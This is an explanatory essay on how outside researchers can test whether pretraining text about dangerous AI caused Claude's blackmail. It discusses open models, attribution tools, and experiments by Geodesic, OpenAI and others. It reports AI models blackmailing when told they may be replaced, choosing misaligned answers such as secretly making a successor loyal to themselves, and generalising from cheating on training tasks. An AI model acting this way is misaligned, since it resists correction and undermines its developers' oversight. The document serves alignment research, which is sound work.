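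The tester first has to restate the claim so that it applies to more than one model. Only Anthropic can test whether science fiction caused Claude's blackmail, but an outsider can test whether a model pretrained without writing about dangerous AI chooses harmful actions less often than one pretrained with it. The tester should decide in advance which text to remove, how to measure misbehaviour and how big a difference would count. Otherwise the tester is as free as the developer was to pick a pleasing result.

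Some claims can't be restated this way. No open corpus contains Anthropic's safety training data or a publisher's licensed archive, so checking claims about them still depends on the company or on an evaluator it gives access to.

The experiment should also match the claim. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, giving it more weight and changing the whole mixture are different experiments, and that a result from one doesn't establish the result of another. Adding frightening stories to a corpus therefore doesn't establish what removing them would do.

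### Open models and tools in late 2026

Open-weight models have public parameters, but their training text is not public. Outsiders can use them to test what further training does, but need a fully open model to remove anything from the pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, which released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for every stage. The Marin and Apertus projects also publish their training data.

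The quickest check is to search the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the longest word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and the model's full training text, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B. The tool keeps the most unusual matches and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds because the researchers sorted the corpus in advance, much like a dictionary.

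A match shows that the model had a chance to learn a phrase, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching document as the cause of the answer. A missing match is even weaker evidence, since a model can pick up an idea from text that uses different words. In computer code, renaming variables is enough to break up a match, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026).

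Because ablations are expensive, outsiders usually work with small models. Researchers have long used Pythia, a suite of models from 2023. But Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that the largest Pythia model scores about the same as guessing on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time. That is probably too few for a test in which a model works through a company's email.

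Ai2 released Olmicro as a modern replacement on 30 November 2026. Its five models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and can read up to 64,000 tokens. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight GPUs, or roughly 200 GPU-hours. The largest takes about a week on 128 GPUs, or more than 21,000 GPU-hours. Ai2 also published 1,707 checkpoints, so a tester can change the data partway through training instead of starting again.

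Outsiders can also check the attribution methods that developers use. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, released free software for several of them and compared the scores with what happened when they retrained a model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from Wikipedia, calculated scores for 50 test passages and retrained the model 400 times. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method had ranked the effects of retraining perfectly:

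| Method | Correlation with retraining | What it analyses |
|---|---:|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | The whole training run |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | A few checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | One checkpoint |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients |

Anthropic used EK-FAC in its 2023 study of influence functions, and Google used TrackStar in its fact-tracing study. In this test on GPT-2, both predicted the effects of retraining only weakly. MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect, but it has to follow training from start to finish, so outsiders can use it only on models they train themselves. GPT-2 is small and old, so the correlations for a commercial model could be quite different.

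Outsiders have already used open data to check one private result, apparently without meaning to. Meta's unpublished experiments found that pirated books raised Llama's score on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, by up to 5.5%. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty studied the same test in OLMo 3. They calculated influence scores for 5.68 million of the model's 1.26 billion training documents and found that its answers relied unusually heavily on literature and other writing about people. When they made the model "unlearn" the most influential literature documents, its score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

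That supports the direction of Meta's result, but not its size. Making a model unlearn a document also isn't the same as never training on it, and Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour suppressed by unlearning can return.

### Does writing about dangerous AI make models misbehave?

*Alignment Pretraining* is the closest public test of Anthropic's explanation for blackmail. Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. The models differed in what they had read about AI:

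- One read ordinary web text.
- One read text from which the team had removed almost all discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other nonhuman minds. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced by repeating some of the rest.
- Others read ordinary web text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves badly. These made up about 1% of the text.
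- Others read ordinary web text plus similar documents in which the AI behaves well.

The team then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The team had written synthetic documents about the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, but not about those in the 1,503 drawn from a textbook. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time.

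The last column shows the results after post-training, when the team told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra bad behaviour, throughout training | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra bad behaviour, only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
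| Extra good behaviour, throughout training | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Extra good behaviour, only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The first two rows matter most for Anthropic's claim because they show the effect of removing real text. Removing it lowered the misalignment rate on article questions by a substantial 14 points, but the model that had read almost nothing about AI still chose the misaligned answer 31% of the time.

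The comparison has some weaknesses. The team trained each model only once, and the model trained on ordinary web text came from an earlier project. That model also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. The bias would therefore have pushed this model's score up towards 50%, which might explain part of the 14 points.

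With the instruction used in the table, post-training reduced the gap between these two models to 6 points, less than half its original size. With other instructions, the remaining gap ranged from 4 to 10 points.

The results for models trained on extra documents about bad behaviour are harder to interpret. When the team added the documents at the end of training, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training. When the team spread them throughout training, the model was better than the ordinary one, at 21% compared with 34%. The team suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it. Spreading the documents out is more realistic, because stories about hostile AI are scattered throughout an ordinary corpus. The result of doing so goes against Anthropic's explanation.

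The team also trained models on public-domain novels with a friendly AI written in, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. This worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things. The result doesn't support the idea that fiction has an especially strong effect on models, though hostile fiction could still have a strong effect even if friendly fiction doesn't.

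A model trained on text about dangerous AI can still do well on these questions without any of these changes. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned answer only 8% of the time after its own post-training.

### When other teams tried it

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a private model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 of the Geodesic documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. It then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

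On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The effect mostly disappeared on other tests. In conversations, the copy trained on bad behaviour usually did about as well as the copy trained on good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference between the three on average.

OpenAI's blackmail test is the most relevant to Anthropic. The copy trained on good behaviour did better than the copy trained on bad behaviour, as Anthropic's explanation would predict. But both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither, so training on thousands of accounts of misbehaving AIs did not make this model more prone to blackmail. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may have made the model focus more on alignment.

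Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic. But OpenAI had hoped this kind of training would work and still published the failure, which makes the result more credible.

Two experiments on open-weight models also found that the effects of such documents are fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented job, choosing crews for trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

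The team then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed it in conversation. If a commercial developer's post-training rewards ruthlessness even occasionally, those rewards could outweigh the effect of a great deal of earlier training text.

When a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, it sometimes starts to behave badly in other ways as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this wider misbehaviour by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The attempt failed.

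Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme had more success. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight Qwen models on documents explaining how an AI should behave and why, and then on example conversations. They tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

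This is good evidence for Anthropic's remedy, and outsiders can check it because the team released its code and the models are public. It doesn't test the cause, because the team didn't remove any data from the models' original pretraining.

### Which part of Anthropic's claim this supports

The open experiments support a modest version of the claim, that training text about AI can change how a model answers questions about what an AI would do, and that some of this change can survive post-training. They support the remedy more strongly, since adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI.

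The Geodesic filter removed news, research papers and safety warnings along with science fiction, so any of these could account for the 14 points. To test whether science fiction was responsible, someone would have to remove only the fiction.

They also leave open whether Anthropic's own post-training contributed to the blackmail. Other developers' post-training provides some hints. Ai2 reports that one stage of OLMo 3's post-training improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced part of the problem to examples that had rewarded the model for complying. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, training for capability improved behaviour on every conversational test except blackmail. Neither result shows what Anthropic's rewards did, but both are reasons to want the missing comparison.

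The open models also differ from Claude in ways that could hide an effect or create one. A model with 6.9 billion parameters can answer a multiple-choice question about betraying its developers, but it can't reliably work through an inbox and plan a threat. A larger model might learn more from the same stories or be better at telling fiction from instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* used a simple form of post-training aimed mainly at misuse and toxic language, while Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution. A company's private corpus may contain more books or fewer forum posts than an open one.

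People who work on open models have interests too. Ai2 promotes outside studies of its models as evidence that openness exposes hidden problems, so it has more reason to publicise a successful trace than a failed one. Geodesic wants to establish "alignment pretraining" as a field, so it gains if pretraining turns out to matter. But it published awkward results, including the poor performance of fiction, even though a group called Hyperstition had supplied stories for some of the experiments. It also released its models, documents and questions, which let OpenAI look for the limits of the effect.

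### Updating the estimate

The odds formula can combine an open test with the developer's own finding. In the earlier example, a favourable result published after five unseen attempts left a reader 71% confident in the claim. An outsider could then test the claim on an open model.

The test's power is the probability that it succeeds if the claim is true. A power of 60% seems reasonable, because a true effect may not show up in a smaller model with different training. If the test also has a 10% chance of succeeding when the claim is false, success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 and raises the reader's confidence to 94%. Failure multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44 and lowers it to 52%.

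The less the open model resembles the developer's, the less either result should change the reader's mind:

| Power of the open test | Confidence if it succeeds | Confidence if it fails |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 95% | 35% |
| 60% | 94% | 52% |
| 20% | 83% | 69% |

A removal test's power also depends on what is removed. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to trace toxic language in a small Pythia model to its training data. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. When the researchers instead scored individual tokens and suppressed the worst ones during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The training text was responsible, but removing whole documents was too crude a test to show it.

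The Geodesic ablation counts as a success for the modest claim that ordinary writing about AI makes a model choose misaligned answers more often. The position bias and the single training runs are reasons to assume a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 10%. At that rate, a reader who was 71% confident in the claim before the ablation should be 88% confident after it.

The Geodesic result adds much less support to the claim that stories about hostile AI were the main source of Claude's blackmail. Anthropic's evidence left the probability of that claim at about 52%, assuming two attempts. If the Geodesic result had a 60% chance of occurring when the claim is true and a 50% chance when it is false, it raises the probability to 57%. OpenAI's failure to make a model more prone to blackmail should lower it again. If that failure had a 40% chance of occurring when the claim is true and a 60% chance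 when it is false, the probability falls to 46%.

These probabilities are guesses, and a reader could reasonably end up a little above 50% instead of a little below. Pretraining a model with and without fiction about hostile AI would give stronger evidence. The largest Olmicro model can handle a long enough prompt and costs little enough to train twice, but it may be too small to blackmail convincingly.
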